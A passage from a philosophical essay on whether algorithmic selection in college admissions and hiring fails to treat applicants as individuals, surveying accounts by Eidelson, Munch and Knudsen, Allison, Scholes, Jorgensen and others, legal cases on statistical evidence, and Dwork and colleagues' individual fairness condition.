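For Eidelson, that something is having a will of one's own. People can reflect on what they want and make choices, and over time those choices give them a character that is partly their own work. Physical separateness can't be the answer, because rocks have it, and conjoined twins, who lack it, are still two individuals, each with her own will. Eidelson argues that judging someone without regard to her choices is like judging a work of art while ignoring everything the artist did to the materials.

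This leads to two conditions. The character condition requires anyone judging Ana to give reasonable weight to relevant and reasonably available evidence of how she has used her autonomy to shape her life. The agency condition requires that predictions about her choices not disparage her capacity to make them. Both conditions allow statistics. Eidelson holds that respect calls for more information about a person, even about race. In his view, an inference from race is disrespectful when it leads someone to neglect evidence of a person's own choices, but ignoring race can also mean misjudging her, for example if racial bias has distorted the marks on her application.

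Ana gains little from the agency condition. Beeghly illustrates it with someone who predicts that she will pick up a baby at a party. He leaves her no say if he thinks that biology compels women to love babies, but he can think that women tend to love babies and still regard her as free not to pick it up. Ana's score likewise reflects only a tendency, since 15 of the 50 past trainees did finish. A tutor who said that people like her were incapable of finishing anything would breach the condition.

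The character condition is more useful to Ana. Suppose she finished two evening courses while working nights, and asked for the day shifts herself so that she could study. If the college's form has no room for either fact, the college fails to treat her as an individual under this condition. It resembles an employer in one of Eidelson's examples, who rejects someone for a criminal record despite obvious evidence that he has rehabilitated himself.

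Adding a box for finished courses might not fix this. If older trainees had usually finished more courses, the learning algorithm could put nearly all the weight on age and lose very little accuracy. Lippert-Rasmussen might not object, because the courses would add hardly any information. Eidelson should object, because the college would be judging Ana by her age when it had evidence of what she had chosen to do. It is unclear how much weight on courses would be reasonable, and the college can't find out by measuring accuracy.

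Beeghly uses the example of the man on the bus against Eidelson too. The man has no reasonable way of learning how the protesters have shaped their lives, so he meets the character condition. He may also meet the agency condition, because he thinks the protesters have chosen badly, which presupposes that they can choose. Eidelson can reply much as Lippert-Rasmussen did, and more easily. On his wider view, discrimination can be disrespectful without failing to treat anyone as an individual, and contempt is disrespectful however little the man knows. Fatima's cup is no problem for Eidelson either, since cups don't make choices. Beeghly's own conclusion is similar, since she thinks the complaint always depends on a deeper value such as respect.

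### Asking why the evidence predicts

Munch and Knudsen think Eidelson was wrong to explain treating people as individuals in terms of respect for their autonomy. In one of their cases, Mohsen, whose opioid addiction has destroyed his capacity for autonomous choice, applies for a job at a grocery store. Patricia, the manager, throws his application away because she has often seen him behave erratically. They argue that she has treated Mohsen as an individual, although he has no autonomy for her to respect, and that she would not have done so if she had relied on racial generalisations. The case depends on an addiction so complete that none of Mohsen's choices are his own. Eidelson has resisted a similar argument about children by doubting that they lack characters of their own making.

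They also object that wrongfully locking someone up violates his autonomy without obviously disregarding his individuality. This objection seems to fail, because Eidelson's conditions apply to forming judgements about people, and a jailer may have judged his prisoner properly.

Their own account centres on agency, the capacity to act on one's beliefs, desires and intentions, and they introduce it with an admissions decision. Muhammad applies to a prestigious college. Parker, the head of admissions, glances at his CV and discards it, because Muhammad's name suggests that he belongs to a racial group with a higher crime rate, and Parker is afraid for the college's reputation. A panicked father in an emergency room who grabs the first person he sees in a white coat also relies on a generalisation, but only Parker seems to have ignored someone's individuality.

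Munch and Knudsen explain the difference by asking why each generalisation holds. Wearing a white coat and being able to help a sick child plausibly have a common cause, which is that the person is a doctor. Nothing similar connects Muhammad's name with a crime he might commit. Parker wanted to know how Muhammad would act, but he used evidence that couldn't show this. Munch and Knudsen's requirement, agency attunement, is to recognise people appropriately as agents, and a selector who relies on evidence like Parker's fails to meet it.

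Lack of time does not excuse this failure. The college with 600 applicants may meet Lippert-Rasmussen's standard without ringing Ana, because ringing everyone would take too long, but the time required has no bearing on whether the college can answer its question from the evidence it has. Munch and Knudsen class the failure as an error about evidence, which is only sometimes also a moral wrong. If Muhammad read the same crime statistics and predicted that he would turn to crime, he would be making Parker's mistake, but it isn't clear that he would be wronging anyone.

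The account also covers what people do together. In another version of the case, Muhammad and Jenny apply as a pair to a college where students mostly learn together. Parker scores their CVs separately, averages the scores and never reads their joint letter. He has treated them only as individuals when he should also have considered them as a pair. Using a classifier to score applicants one at a time and then averaging the results would be the same mistake. In a third version, Muhammad's references explain that he painted graffiti only because he had fallen in with a bad crew, and that a college place would help him get back on track. Parker throws the application away, and so blames Muhammad alone for what the crew did.

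Ana can make a similar complaint about her earlier course. The college has counted the training company's bankruptcy as something she did. She doesn't need to show that leaving a course early is a poor predictor in general, and for most applicants it may be good evidence of how they act.

Munch and Knudsen's account faces a difficulty because whether Ana finishes doesn't depend only on how she acts. Suppose trainees from one part of town drop out more often because their last bus leaves before the evening class ends. The connection is causal and would affect Ana if she lived there, but it has nothing to do with her beliefs or intentions. Munch and Knudsen call explanations that cite people's social position "structural", and they hold that a selector who judges by social position alone disregards individuality. But a college that wants to know who will finish still has a reason to ask about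 the bus. Selectors also can't tell from past records which correlations have the right sort of explanation, so someone has to examine the features to find out.

### One refusal and many refusals

So far, it has made no difference whether Ana is treated this way once or everywhere she goes. Allison argues in *Stigma, Stereotype, and Self-Presentation* that being treated this way everywhere can be a different kind of wrong. A new graduate student mixes up some technical terms in a philosophy seminar. A senior student concludes that she is unsophisticated and tells the others so behind her back, although anyone listening properly would have noticed how perceptive she was. He has breached Eidelson's character condition, and so has a community that shames a woman with a criminal conviction as if the crime were all there was to her. Allison accepts that both the senior student and the community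 fail to respect autonomy, but thinks the community also does something worse, which Eidelson's account can't explain.

The seminar student has to put up with only one colleague and can look for better company, while the convicted woman meets the same judgement in many areas of her life. According to Allison, people form a coherent sense of who they are partly through dealing with others, so they need basic control over how others understand them. Stigma threatens that control, and with it the person's capacity to function as an agent. Allison regards isolated misunderstandings as an ordinary part of life that doesn't threaten either.

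By this standard, Ana has little to complain about if one college refuses her. But if every college in the region bought software that counts an abandoned course against applicants, and employers later bought it too, she would have hardly anywhere left to present herself as something other than a person who gives up. Hinsch's test of the burdens of a whole practice leads to a similar conclusion, but he is concerned with how many opportunities a person loses, while Allison is concerned with whether the person can still influence how others see them.

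Allison can also explain why few people complain about a flattering generalisation. Workers who think their boss can do no wrong aren't paying attention to his individual qualities, but he can find people elsewhere who know him better, and he probably likes how the workers see him. An applicant whom the college admits with a score of 0.80 is in a similar position.

Extending this account from stigma to selection raises two problems. First, stigma involves people who hold a low opinion of someone and show it. If software refuses Ana and nobody reads her file, nobody at the college has formed an opinion of her, so any damage to her sense of herself must come from how she and others interpret the refusals. Second, the account makes the harm depend on other institutions. A college could begin contributing to it without changing anything, because its neighbours had bought the same software.

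*On Public-identity Disempowerment* (Valentini 2022) offers a related account that a single college could apply. Valentini argues that people have an interest in having the power to show others what kind of person they are. Someone has this power if others would reliably form a reasonably accurate picture of her whenever she acted openly and without deceiving anyone. Valentini doesn't think statistics always take this power away. For example, an insurer who charges young men more isn't labelling each of them reckless. She also quotes a Black man who was denied this power. He was jogging near his home in a mostly white neighbourhood when a police officer forced him to the ground at gunpoint, treating him as a criminal regardless of anything he did.

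Valentini holds that the final judgement of a person must respond to that person's conduct. The college could check this by changing the answers about conduct on Ana's form and running the classifier again. If she would still have scored 0.30 after finishing five courses with perfect attendance, nothing she did could have changed the college's view of her. If the score rises, the college is responding to her conduct, but only to the conduct the form asks about.

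### What Scholes claims about hiring

Scholes is the only one of these philosophers to write mainly about job applicants. Her main example, like one of Binns's, concerns smokers. An employer with twelve good candidates can interview only five, and drops the two who smoke because of research on smokers' average productivity. This is lawful wherever the law doesn't protect smokers, and Scholes observes that the main philosophical accounts of wrongful discrimination give little reason to worry about it. She claims that the practice "does warrant moral concern", but says that a full evaluation, including the employer's side, might find it justified.

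Scholes distinguishes direct evidence about a person from a group proxy. An engineering degree is evidence of what an applicant can do. Even a degree in an unrelated subject is evidence that she can read and write to a certain level and finish a long project. Smoking or living in a certain neighbourhood connects her with a group average but is not evidence about her own work. Schauer would reply that employers know what degrees are worth only from other people who had them. Scholes accepts that traditional methods may rely on such correlations, but insists that the information itself is about the individual's own record.

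Scholes then explains why a proxy that is acceptable in insurance may be troubling in hiring. People who buy insurance know that the company will price them as an average, and they accept this in return for protection. Job applicants often don't know which answers will count against them. Work is also a large part of who people are, so Scholes thinks it can be degrading for an employer to see applicants simply as "bundles of risks". And a smoker who guesses why an employer is asking about smoking has only bad options: he can quit, lie, or lose his chance by telling the truth or refusing to answer.

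She also worries that low expectations can bring about what they predict. At one company in West Africa, head office encouraged British managers to promote African staff. The managers promoted them but expected them to do badly, and took responsibilities away from their new posts. The staff then had no opportunity to show that they could do the work, and people screened out by a classifier have no such opportunity either.

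Scholes's distinction is a useful guide to choosing features, but it wouldn't have helped Ana. Her answer about whether she has left a course early looks like direct evidence because it concerns her own record as a student, but it is the most misleading answer on her form. The distinction also leads Scholes to disagree with Eidelson. She is uneasy about an employer counting smoking at all, while Eidelson's conditions allow it as long as the employer also gives due weight to the applicant's own choices.

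### From the requirement to fairness measures

Clinton Castro's *What's Wrong with Machine Bias* (2019) brought the duty to treat people as individuals into the debate about algorithms. In a line that Munch and Knudsen quote, Castro says that our treatment of people "should have an eye on the content of their character", and not that of their groups. Computer scientists test classifiers with measures of group fairness, which compare a statistic such as the acceptance rate or error rate across groups. Castro's principle alone doesn't determine which of these measures a college should use, if any.

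In *People are not coins* (2022), Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues argue for a more definite link, in reply to the philosopher Brian Hedden. Hedden imagined that each person receives a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads. An algorithm reads the label and predicts heads if the chance is above one half. It seems perfectly fair, since it judges people only by their own coins. Hedden then divided the people between two rooms and showed that the algorithm could violate ten of the eleven fairness measures he considered.

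In an invented example, one room has 50 people with coins marked 0.9 and 50 with coins marked 0.1. The other has 50 people with coins marked 0.6 and 50 with coins marked 0.4. The algorithm predicts heads for the 50 people in each room with the higher-marked coins, and on average 50 coins in each room land heads. In the first room, an average of five of those heads come from coins marked 0.1, so the algorithm misses 10 per cent of the people whose coins land heads. In the second, 20 come from coins marked 0.4, so it misses 40 per cent. The error rates are very unequal, although nobody has been treated unfairly. Calibration is the fairness measure that is still satisfied, because about 90 per cent of the coins marked 0.9 land heads, and the other labels are equally accurate.

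Viganò and colleagues accept this for coins but not for most predictions about people. Tossing a coin a thousand times shows its chance of landing heads, but the college cannot put Ana through the course a thousand times, so it uses data on a thousand other people. They argue that this difference matters morally, because predicting what someone will do from what others did treats her as a specimen of a type. Their objection would apply to an insurer who set a driver's premium using data on other drivers her age, but not to one who used only her own driving history.

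The paper doesn't conclude that the second insurer must stop. It treats the duty to treat people as individuals as *pro tanto*, meaning that it always counts but other duties can outweigh it. A doctor in an emergency may have to rely on group statistics to save a life, and information about the individual may be unobtainable or too expensive. (Lawyers argue about a similar duty in criminal trials, the setting for Renée Jorgensen's account of treating people as individuals.) A college that departs from the duty needs a justification, and the benefits may not be enough unless its mistakes also fall proportionately on different groups. One candidate for making them proportionate is equalised odds, a fairness measure that requires error rates to be the same in each group. The paper claims only that Hedden's coin example doesn't rule out any of the fairness measures, not that it has found the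 right one.

This conclusion is modest and the logic is sound, but the premise about other people's data is weaker. Viganò and colleagues support it partly with interviews in which some people accepted predictions from a person's own past behaviour but objected to predictions from other people's. They also cite Lippert-Rasmussen and Eidelson as defenders of the duty, but neither thinks that using other people's data breaches it. On Eidelson's conditions, the college can use the records of all 1,000 past trainees without owing anyone a justification, as long as it gives Ana's own choices reasonable weight. The premise is closer to a version of the ban on generalising that allows exceptions, and it has the same problem, because even predicting from a driver's own record requires a generalisation about how consistently people drive.

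Even if the premise is right, a fairness measure wouldn't give Ana what she asked for. Suppose the college tests its classifier on past trainees, the only people it can check, and finds that it would have turned away 40 per cent of the women who finished and 10 per cent of the men who finished. The college adjusts the cut-offs until the two rates are equal. Women as a group then have less to complain about, and Ana may get in, but the college still hasn't asked what happened in March 2024.

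### What each account asks of a college

The accounts disagree less about whether a college may use a classifier than about what should go into it.

| Account | Can a classifier satisfy it? | Features to use or drop | What the selector must do besides scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lippert-Rasmussen: all relevant information | Yes, if its features cover everything relevant that the college could reasonably find out | Use group statistics and personal facts alike; drop only what is irrelevant | Look up or ask for missing facts when the cost is reasonable |
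| Eidelson: respect for autonomy | Yes, if evidence of applicants' choices gets reasonable weight | Add features that record choices; others may stay beside them | Check the weights, and never take a low score to mean that someone is incapable |
| Munch and Knudsen: agency attunement | Yes, if its features have a plausible link to how applicants act | Drop mere correlations; add joint work where people apply together | Ask why each feature predicts, and whose act it records |
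| Allison: self-presentation | Usually, if applicants can still make their own impression elsewhere | No fixed list; take most care over a fact that counts against someone everywhere | Find out whether other selectors use the same system |
| Scholes: concern about proxies in hiring | It can avoid most of the concern by using direct evidence of ability to do the job | Use qualifications and work history; drop smoking, neighbourhood and height | Tell applicants what counts, and consider what they have done as well as the risk they pose |
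| Viganò and colleagues: a duty that others can outweigh | Not if it learns from other people's records, though other duties may justify using it | Prefer the applicant's own history where there is enough of it | Justify the departure, and compare errors across groups |

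## Whether objections to statistical evidence in court apply to admissions and hiring

Courts are often unwilling to decide a case on what similar people did, even when the statistical evidence is very strong. The standard example is the gatecrasher, which Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012) discuss in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*. A thousand people are at a stadium event, but only ten bought tickets. Prosecutors charge one of the thousand, John, with entering without paying. Their only evidence is that he was there. The probability that he is guilty is 0.99, yet most people think it would be wrong to convict him.

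People who object to convicting on statistical evidence would convict on a video that was equally likely to mislead them, so the probability of error can't be the problem. Enoch and colleagues compare two equally reliable pieces of evidence about a bus that caused an accident. In one case, a witness who is right about 70 per cent of the time says that the bus belonged to the Blue Bus Company. In the other, there is no witness, but the company owns 70 per cent of the buses in the area. Courts generally accept the witness's testimony but not the market share, although either would lead them to blame the wrong company about three times in ten. Psychologists have confirmed that people judge this way, a result the philosopher Ross calls the Wells effect.

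The college rejected Ana because she had a 0.70 chance of dropping out. If a 0.99 probability is not enough to rule against John, 0.70 seems far too low to justify rejecting her, unless the objection depends on something specific to courts.

### The smuggler's other seven trips

A real case, *United States v. Shonubi*, is similar to Ana's complaint. Charles Shonubi brought 427.4 grams of heroin into the United States from Nigeria. As Judge Cardamone (1993) recounted in the first appeal, a jury convicted him, and the government proved he had made seven other trips for the same purpose. Nobody knew how much he had carried on those trips. The trial court multiplied 427.4 by eight and sentenced him for 3,419 grams.

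The appeal court sent the case back for specific evidence. Prosecutors then offered statistics on the average loads of other smugglers arrested at the same airport, and the trial court based a new sentence on them. The appeal court sent the case back again. Jorgensen, in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law* (2021), quotes Judge Newman's explanation that the figures "relate to drug trafficking generally and not to Shonubi specifically".

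Ana could say the same about the 50 past trainees. But the court had already rejected an estimate based entirely on Shonubi's own conduct, so its rule was stricter than a ban on judging people by others. As the Second Circuit noted in *United States v. Pauling* (2019), it had approved of testing four of the 103 balloons inside Shonubi's body and estimating the contents of the rest, but it would not accept an estimate for one trip based on another. A college that followed this rule could not use Ana's results in two finished evening courses to predict how she would do in a third, even though defenders of individual justice like this kind of evidence best.

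### What the figures lack

Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, suggests that people find statistical evidence inadequate because it lacks a causal link to what the accused supposedly did. In her example, Mrs Smith swerves one night to avoid a weaving taxi, hits a parked car and breaks both legs. She couldn't see the taxi's colour, but Red Cab ran 60% of the town's taxis that night. A civil court needs only to find it more probable than not that Red Cab was responsible, so a probability of 0.6 seems to be enough. But Red Cab's share of the taxis neither caused the accident nor resulted from it.

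A witness who thought the cab looked red would supply the missing causal link, because the cab would have looked red to the witness because it was red. Evidence that Red Cab had given its drivers a party that evening, which turned into a drunken brawl, would also supply a link, because the party would help explain why one of them was weaving. The link could also be a common cause. If a drunk driver crashed a red cab four blocks further on, his drunkenness could explain both accidents.

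Thomson does not object to numbers as such. For example, a rejected job applicant might show that an employer's staff differs greatly in racial make-up from the local population. Thomson counts those figures as individualised evidence, because an intention to discriminate would explain both the figures and the rejection.

She admits that it is hard to explain why a causal link should matter so much. Her answer is that it provides something like a guarantee, and that the more others stand to lose if we are wrong, the better the guarantee we need. Someone who put cold chicken in the fridge this morning can tell a friend it is there without checking that nobody has stolen it, since the friend risks only a wasted walk to the kitchen. But if the friend would suffer a terrible loss if the chicken were gone, the person who put it there should look first.

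By this test, Ana's move to day shifts is individualised evidence that she will finish, because it would help explain why she finished. But some answers on a form also pass the test. "Yes, I work nights" passes if night work makes people miss classes. Like any rule that requires causally relevant features, Thomson's test excludes some classifiers but not all.

Enoch and colleagues argue instead that the problem with statistical evidence is that it lacks sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. If John had bought a ticket, about 99 per cent of the crowd would still have been gatecrashers, and a court relying on that figure would still have convicted him. A court relying on a video would probably not have convicted him, because the video would probably have shown him at the ticket office.

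They then argue that courts should not exclude evidence merely for being insensitive. Suppose parents had to choose the criminal courts under which their children would live. One system convicts only on sensitive evidence, while the other also uses statistics and convicts fewer innocent people. Enoch and colleagues think choosing the first system would be a kind of fetishism. They think courts are justified in distrusting statistics because of how relying on them affects behaviour. If John is standing outside the stadium and knows that the court will convict everyone inside, buying a ticket won't protect him, so the law gives him almost no reason to buy one.

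### Sentencing by forecast

Software that estimates whether an offender will commit another crime is a closer legal parallel to a college's classifier than the gatecrashing and smuggling cases, which concern past facts. In 2013 Eric Loomis was convicted in Wisconsin of attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The judge cited his scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that makes such estimates, in sentencing him to six years in prison and five years of supervision afterwards. Loomis objected that the company kept the program's workings secret, that the program took account of his sex, and that he had a right to an individualised sentence.

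In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a sentence and said that a judge could weigh a COMPAS risk score alongside other evidence, but that the score could not be the determinative factor. Colleges can give the same assurance about their own scores, but if it is unjust to hold strangers' conduct against someone, it is still unjust when the score counts for only a third of the decision.

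Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, criticises the court for not examining which variables the program used, how it weighted them or which population it compared Loomis with. Criminal courts have traditionally examined what a particular defendant intended and could control. More broadly, Geddes argues that when judges rely on a score, defendants lose their part in shaping what the court knows about them, and judges weigh their halting statements against a number that looks objective. Geddes cites a study in which giving judges risk scores turned poverty from a reason for leniency into a reason for prison, which suggests that a score can strongly influence a sentence even as "one factor among others".

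In one of Geddes's examples, an employer choosing between three applicants uses an algorithm trained on people like two of them but on no one like the third, so it never recommends the third. This would not always happen, because a working classifier would score her by her partial resemblance to the people it was trained on, and might even score her highly. But the score would be a poor guess, and the employer might not know that.

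Jorgensen thinks that courts and police can use such predictions in principle. The right to be treated as an individual can't simply be a right to personalised decisions, because a program with enough variables can personalise a sentence very finely. Jorgensen understands it as a claim to a fair share of the benefits and burdens of the law. Legal procedures must be justifiable to each person subject to them, and the fact that others broke the law is no justification for making this person bear extra costs. This leads to three conditions for using any fact as a predictor:

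- **Control.** People must be able to change or avoid it by their own deliberate choices.
- **Transparency.** They must be able to find out that it counts, and roughly how, so that they can act on the knowledge or campaign against it.
- **Burdens.** Where it imposes extra burdens that people can't avoid, the benefits to those same people must outweigh them.

Age, sex and race do not meet all three conditions. Neither do facts such as neighbourhood, income, education level and friends' arrests, which Jorgensen regards as signs of an unjust distribution of advantages. Using them would further disadvantage people who had already lost out. Buying large quantities of ammonium nitrate fertiliser could meet the conditions, because it has a robust connection with making bombs and most people can easily avoid it. Jorgensen suspects that few predictive programs now used in criminal justice would satisfy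 all three, and sees more promise in predicting financial fraud.

Dancy (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Equality*, also wants to limit the variables used in risk scores. Financial stress, parental neglect and experiences of domestic violence can all raise a person's score. Dancy argues that punishment should respond to the choices people make when they have options and the knowledge and resources to pursue them. Dancy also argues that talk of "algorithmic inequality" misses part of what is wrong. A program could treat every group equally and still raise a man's score because his parents neglected him.

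Sabera (2025) argues in *Beyond "Fairness"* that predictive punishment is wrong however fair it is, so removing such variables would not be enough. Sabera combines Eidelson's autonomy account with negative retributivism, the view that courts may punish only the guilty, and no more than their offences deserve. If a judge adds two years to a sentence for a crime the prisoner may commit later, the prisoner serves those years for something he hasn't done. Sabera objects that Jorgensen's control condition assumes a prediction could justify extra punishment. The condition is also hard to apply, since facts that people seem to control often depend on facts they don't. For example, COMPAS includes questions about how often a person feels discouraged and who his friends are, and growing up in a poor, high-crime area affects both answers.

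### How far a refusal resembles a verdict

By the time of John's trial, he has either paid or not paid. If he paid, there may be a ticket stub or a bank record, and a court that refuses to convict on the 0.99 probability can tell the prosecutors to look for such evidence. When Ana applies, she has neither finished the course nor dropped out, so the college can look for causes of her finishing, such as the day shifts, but not for evidence left by it. The college's belief about her also can't be sensitive to the outcome in the way a court's can. She might finish only because a friend helps her in February, and nothing in her September application could reflect that, whether software or a tutor reads it. A college that insisted on sensitivity could hardly use predictions to select students.

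This difference can't be the whole answer, because Loomis's risk scores were also about the future. Geddes accepts that determining the past and predicting the future are distinct tasks, but thinks the same moral objection applies to both. If Ana's case differs from Loomis's, it is because of how the decision affects her.

A selection decision allocates a scarce place. A court that acquits John for lack of evidence does not have to imprison somebody else instead. But if a college with 60 applicants for 30 places ignores the scores and admits Ana, it must refuse another applicant, perhaps Ben, on some other ground. The presumption of innocence works because it can apply to everyone at once, but presuming that all 60 applicants will finish would not help the college choose among them. Thomson's argument is also weaker here. She demands a better guarantee when acting on a mistake would do much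 more harm than failing to act, but in selection the two mistakes do about the same harm to different applicants.

Punishment also takes away something to which a person already has a claim. Sabera's objection depends on this, because only what a person has done can justify the state in depriving him of liberty. Ana had no place at the college to lose. She may have a claim only to fair consideration, which could require the college to check the date of the bankruptcy but not to admit her. We therefore cannot infer from a view about what people deserve to suffer that refusing her was unjust.

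Selectors still have reason for concern, however, because a refusal may do more damage than a punishment. John might get a small fine, while an applicant who loses the only nursing course within reach could lose a career. If courts hesitated to rely on statistics only because the losses were so large, that applicant would have a stronger objection than John. But courts also hesitate in civil suits like Mrs Smith's, where Red Cab stands to lose only money.

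Some selection decisions also concern the past. Suppose a university offers a scholarship for the best dissertation, and a committee with no time to read the dissertations gives it to a student from the department that usually wins. The scholarship is a reward for work already done, so the other candidates can complain that the committee judged them by their predecessors. Or suppose nine in ten essays that come through a certain tutoring agency are ghost-written, and a college rejects an applicant because she used the agency. The college has in effect found her guilty of cheating. Whether she wrote the essay is a fact about the past, and the college could question her about it. The gatecrasher objection therefore applies in full, even though she is only applying for a place.

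### A hiring model under Jorgensen's conditions

Jorgensen reads the right as specific to criminal law but allows that a related moral claim may hold elsewhere. An applicant can usually try another employer, whereas nobody can opt out of the criminal law. The conditions are still worth applying to a hiring model. The incentive argument that Enoch and colleagues make about John separately supports the control condition, because someone whom employers will reject for her neighbourhood has less reason to train for the job.

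Imagine a care home that has ten vacancies and 80 applicants, and uses a classifier to predict who will still be working there after a year. The table applies the conditions to facts it might use. (Employment law already restricts some of them.)

| Feature | Can applicants control it? | What happens if the home announces it? | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, sex or race | No | They can object but not adapt | No |
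| Neighbourhood | Hardly, if they are poor | The same, unless they can afford to move | No |
| Gaps in employment | Sometimes; illness and redundancy also cause them | Some will avoid gaps and others can't | Only if the home takes account of the reason |
| Web browser used to apply | Yes | Everyone switches, and it stops predicting | No |
| Care certificate | Yes, if they can pay for the course | They take the course and become better carers | Yes, if the course is free or the home will train people |
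| Score on a sample of the work | Largely, with practice | They practise the work | Yes, if everyone can practise |

Jorgensen's discussion of secrecy explains why the browser fails. Organisations often keep predictors secret so that people can't game them. But gaming does harm only when a predictor is weakly connected to what the organisation wants and people can easily change it without changing anything else. Students who practise for the LSAT, the American law school admission test, improve the reasoning that law schools want, although Jorgensen notes that equally promising students who can't afford preparation lose out. An employer that hides a feature for fear of gaming therefore has reason to doubt that the feature is closely connected to what it wants. Jorgensen does allow that secret predictors may be acceptable in many administrative decisions outside criminal law, so the home might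 have more freedom to use them than the police.

The analogy with crime fails for certificates. Jorgensen excludes education level from crime prediction because poor schooling is a disadvantage, not an offence. Poor schooling is a disadvantage in hiring too, but care workers need to know how to lift a frail person safely. The care home can't ignore whether applicants know this, though it could teach them. Distance from work raises the same difficulty, as the trainees' last bus did, but the home could arrange transport instead of marking down everyone from one side of town.

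Publishing the list is not enough if applicants learn about it too late. Jorgensen objects that deep machine learning can find unexpected correlations and give harmless past behaviour a new significance. If the college started counting early departures in 2026, even a trainee who had left a course out of boredom in 2024 could say that she had no warning. Leaving a course is usually a choice, so the feature might pass the control condition in general but fail it in Ana's case. This is a reason to let applicants explain an answer even when the feature has passed.

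The burdens condition is the hardest to meet. More accurate hiring benefits the home and its residents, but not a rejected applicant. The home could say that rejection spares people a job they would soon have left, but this doesn't apply to those who would have stayed. Taken literally, the condition would exclude almost any feature that imposes a burden applicants can't avoid. A free course would let applicants avoid the burden of lacking a certificate, but if all 80 earned one, 70 still wouldn't get a job, whereas everybody can stay out of prison by obeying the law.

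## What formal results say about scoring one person

The college says it treats similar applicants similarly, and that Ana's chance of finishing is 0.30. Ana replies that 0.30 isn't *her* chance. Computer scientists and statisticians have tried to work out exactly what such statements mean, and some of their results show how much of this dispute can't be settled by calculation.

### A formula for treating like cases alike

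Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, gave individual fairness its usual mathematical form. For every pair of applicants x and y, they require that

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

M is the classifier. In this version it assigns each applicant a probability of each outcome, so M(x) might be a 40 per cent chance of a place and a 60 per cent chance of a refusal. The term on the right, d(x, y), measures how different the two applicants are for the purpose of this decision, and it is 0 if they don't differ in any relevant way. D measures how differently the classifier treats them. When the only outcomes are a place and a refusal, D can be the gap between their chances of a place. The difference in treatment, D, must never be larger than the difference between the applicants, d(x, y).

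Suppose the college puts the distance between Ana and Ben at 0.05. If Ana has a 40 per cent chance of a place, Ben's chance must be between 35 and 45 per cent. An ordinary cut-off breaks this rule. If the cut-off is 0.5, an applicant who scores 0.51 is certain to get in and one who scores 0.49 is certain not to, so their chances differ by 100 percentage points although the two may hardly differ. To follow the rule, the college would have to let the chance of a place rise gradually with the score and leave many cases to luck.

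The condition can detect unfairness that comparisons between groups miss. In *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, Fleisher describes a college that vets majority applicants carefully but picks minority applicants at random to fill their share of places. Both groups have the same acceptance rate, but a hard-working minority applicant has a much lower chance of admission than a majority applicant with the same record. The condition forbids this difference.

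The formula doesn't deliver individual justice, however. Binns's point about classifiers applies here too. Applicants at distance 0 from one another are still a group, and the formula requires them to have identical chances, whatever the college left out when it measured the distance. The formula also doesn't restrict how the college arrives at those chances. A tutor who interviewed everyone at length and never looked at past records could satisfy it, and so could a classifier that used only past records, so satisfying it is no evidence that the college avoided generalising.

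### Who decides what counts as similar

Dwork and colleagues leave the choice of d to society. They want d to be public and open to revision, and suggest that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it. Fleisher argues that choosing d settles most of the moral questions, so the condition can't serve as a definition of fairness.

A college could satisfy the condition by rejecting everybody. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that treating everyone identically always passes, and they choose the passing classifier that best serves the institution, which would normally rule out rejecting everyone. But this choice doesn't deal with Fleisher's other example, in which the makers of a crime-prediction program raise everyone's risk score by the same amount for no reason. Similar people still get similar scores, but everyone scored has a complaint.

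Fleisher also compares two universities. One trains its classifier on past decisions that favoured white applicants, and the classifier predicts success accurately because racism on campus holds Black students back. The other adds points to Black applicants' test scores, partly because they usually have less access to test preparation. Each university could specify a d under which its own practice satisfies the inequality, so people who think the first practice is worse must base that judgement on something else.

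Some researchers have tried to learn d by asking panels of people which applicants are alike. Averaging over a large panel removes random errors but not shared ones. If most panellists think a career gap matters more on a woman's application than on a man's, the college will build that opinion into its measure. Fleisher's last objection is that some values have no common scale. Suppose the tutors can't say whether excellent marks count for more or less than three years spent caring for a relative. If the two counted exactly equally, one extra mark would decide the matter, but the tutors are just as unsure after adding it. The college could still pick a number for the distance between two such applicants, but it would be inventing a way to weigh marks against caring that its tutors say they don't have.

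Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2021), in *Proceed with Caution*, make a more radical criticism. They argue that in an unjust society classifiers fail even to treat like cases alike. Their example is a US mortgage lender whose software accurately predicts who will default. It refuses a single mother who has gaps in her employment because she couldn't find affordable childcare. It also refuses a couple from a district where lenders once denied loans on racial grounds and the schools are still underfunded, and a third applicant who is equally risky but has faced none of these obstacles. The lender treats all three cases as alike, but Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach argue that they differ, because injustice helped to produce the risk in the first two and not in the third. Removing race from the data wouldn't solve the problem. Districts that lenders shunned tend to have more pavement and fewer trees,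 so even a neighbourhood's average temperature can carry information about race.

Dwork and colleagues' condition can't capture this complaint, because it only limits how differently a lender may treat similar people and never requires the lender to treat different people differently. If everyone in the example gets the same refusal, D is 0 and the inequality holds whatever d is. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach think people have to fill this gap by finding out how injustice has affected applicants and deliberating about what follows.

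A lender might answer that the state should help the single mother, not a bank that expects her to default. That answer is weaker for a college, which could provide childcare and so change the outcome it is predicting. But even a college that accepted the whole argument might still not give Ana individual justice. If it added a fixed bonus for applicants from certain districts, it would again be judging her by an average.

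### Which people are like Ana?

Suppose the college adds a question about career gaps. Ana has one, which she spent caring for a relative. Ten of the 50 past trainees with her other answers had the same kind of gap, and seven of them finished, so her score rises from 0.30 to 0.70 and the college admits her. Then the college also asks how far away applicants live. Ana lives far away, as did four of those ten, and only one of the four finished. Her score falls to 0.25 and the college rejects her again.

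The table shows how little we can infer from the smaller groups. The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals, calculated by Wilson's method. Roughly, they contain the long-run finishing rates that fit the record reasonably well.

| Whose record the college uses | Finished | Ana's score | Range | Her score if one more had finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone with her original answers | 15 of 50 | 0.30 | 0.19 to 0.44 | 0.32 |
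| Those who also had a gap for caring | 7 of 10 | 0.70 | 0.40 to 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Those who also lived far away | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 0.05 to 0.70 | 0.50 |

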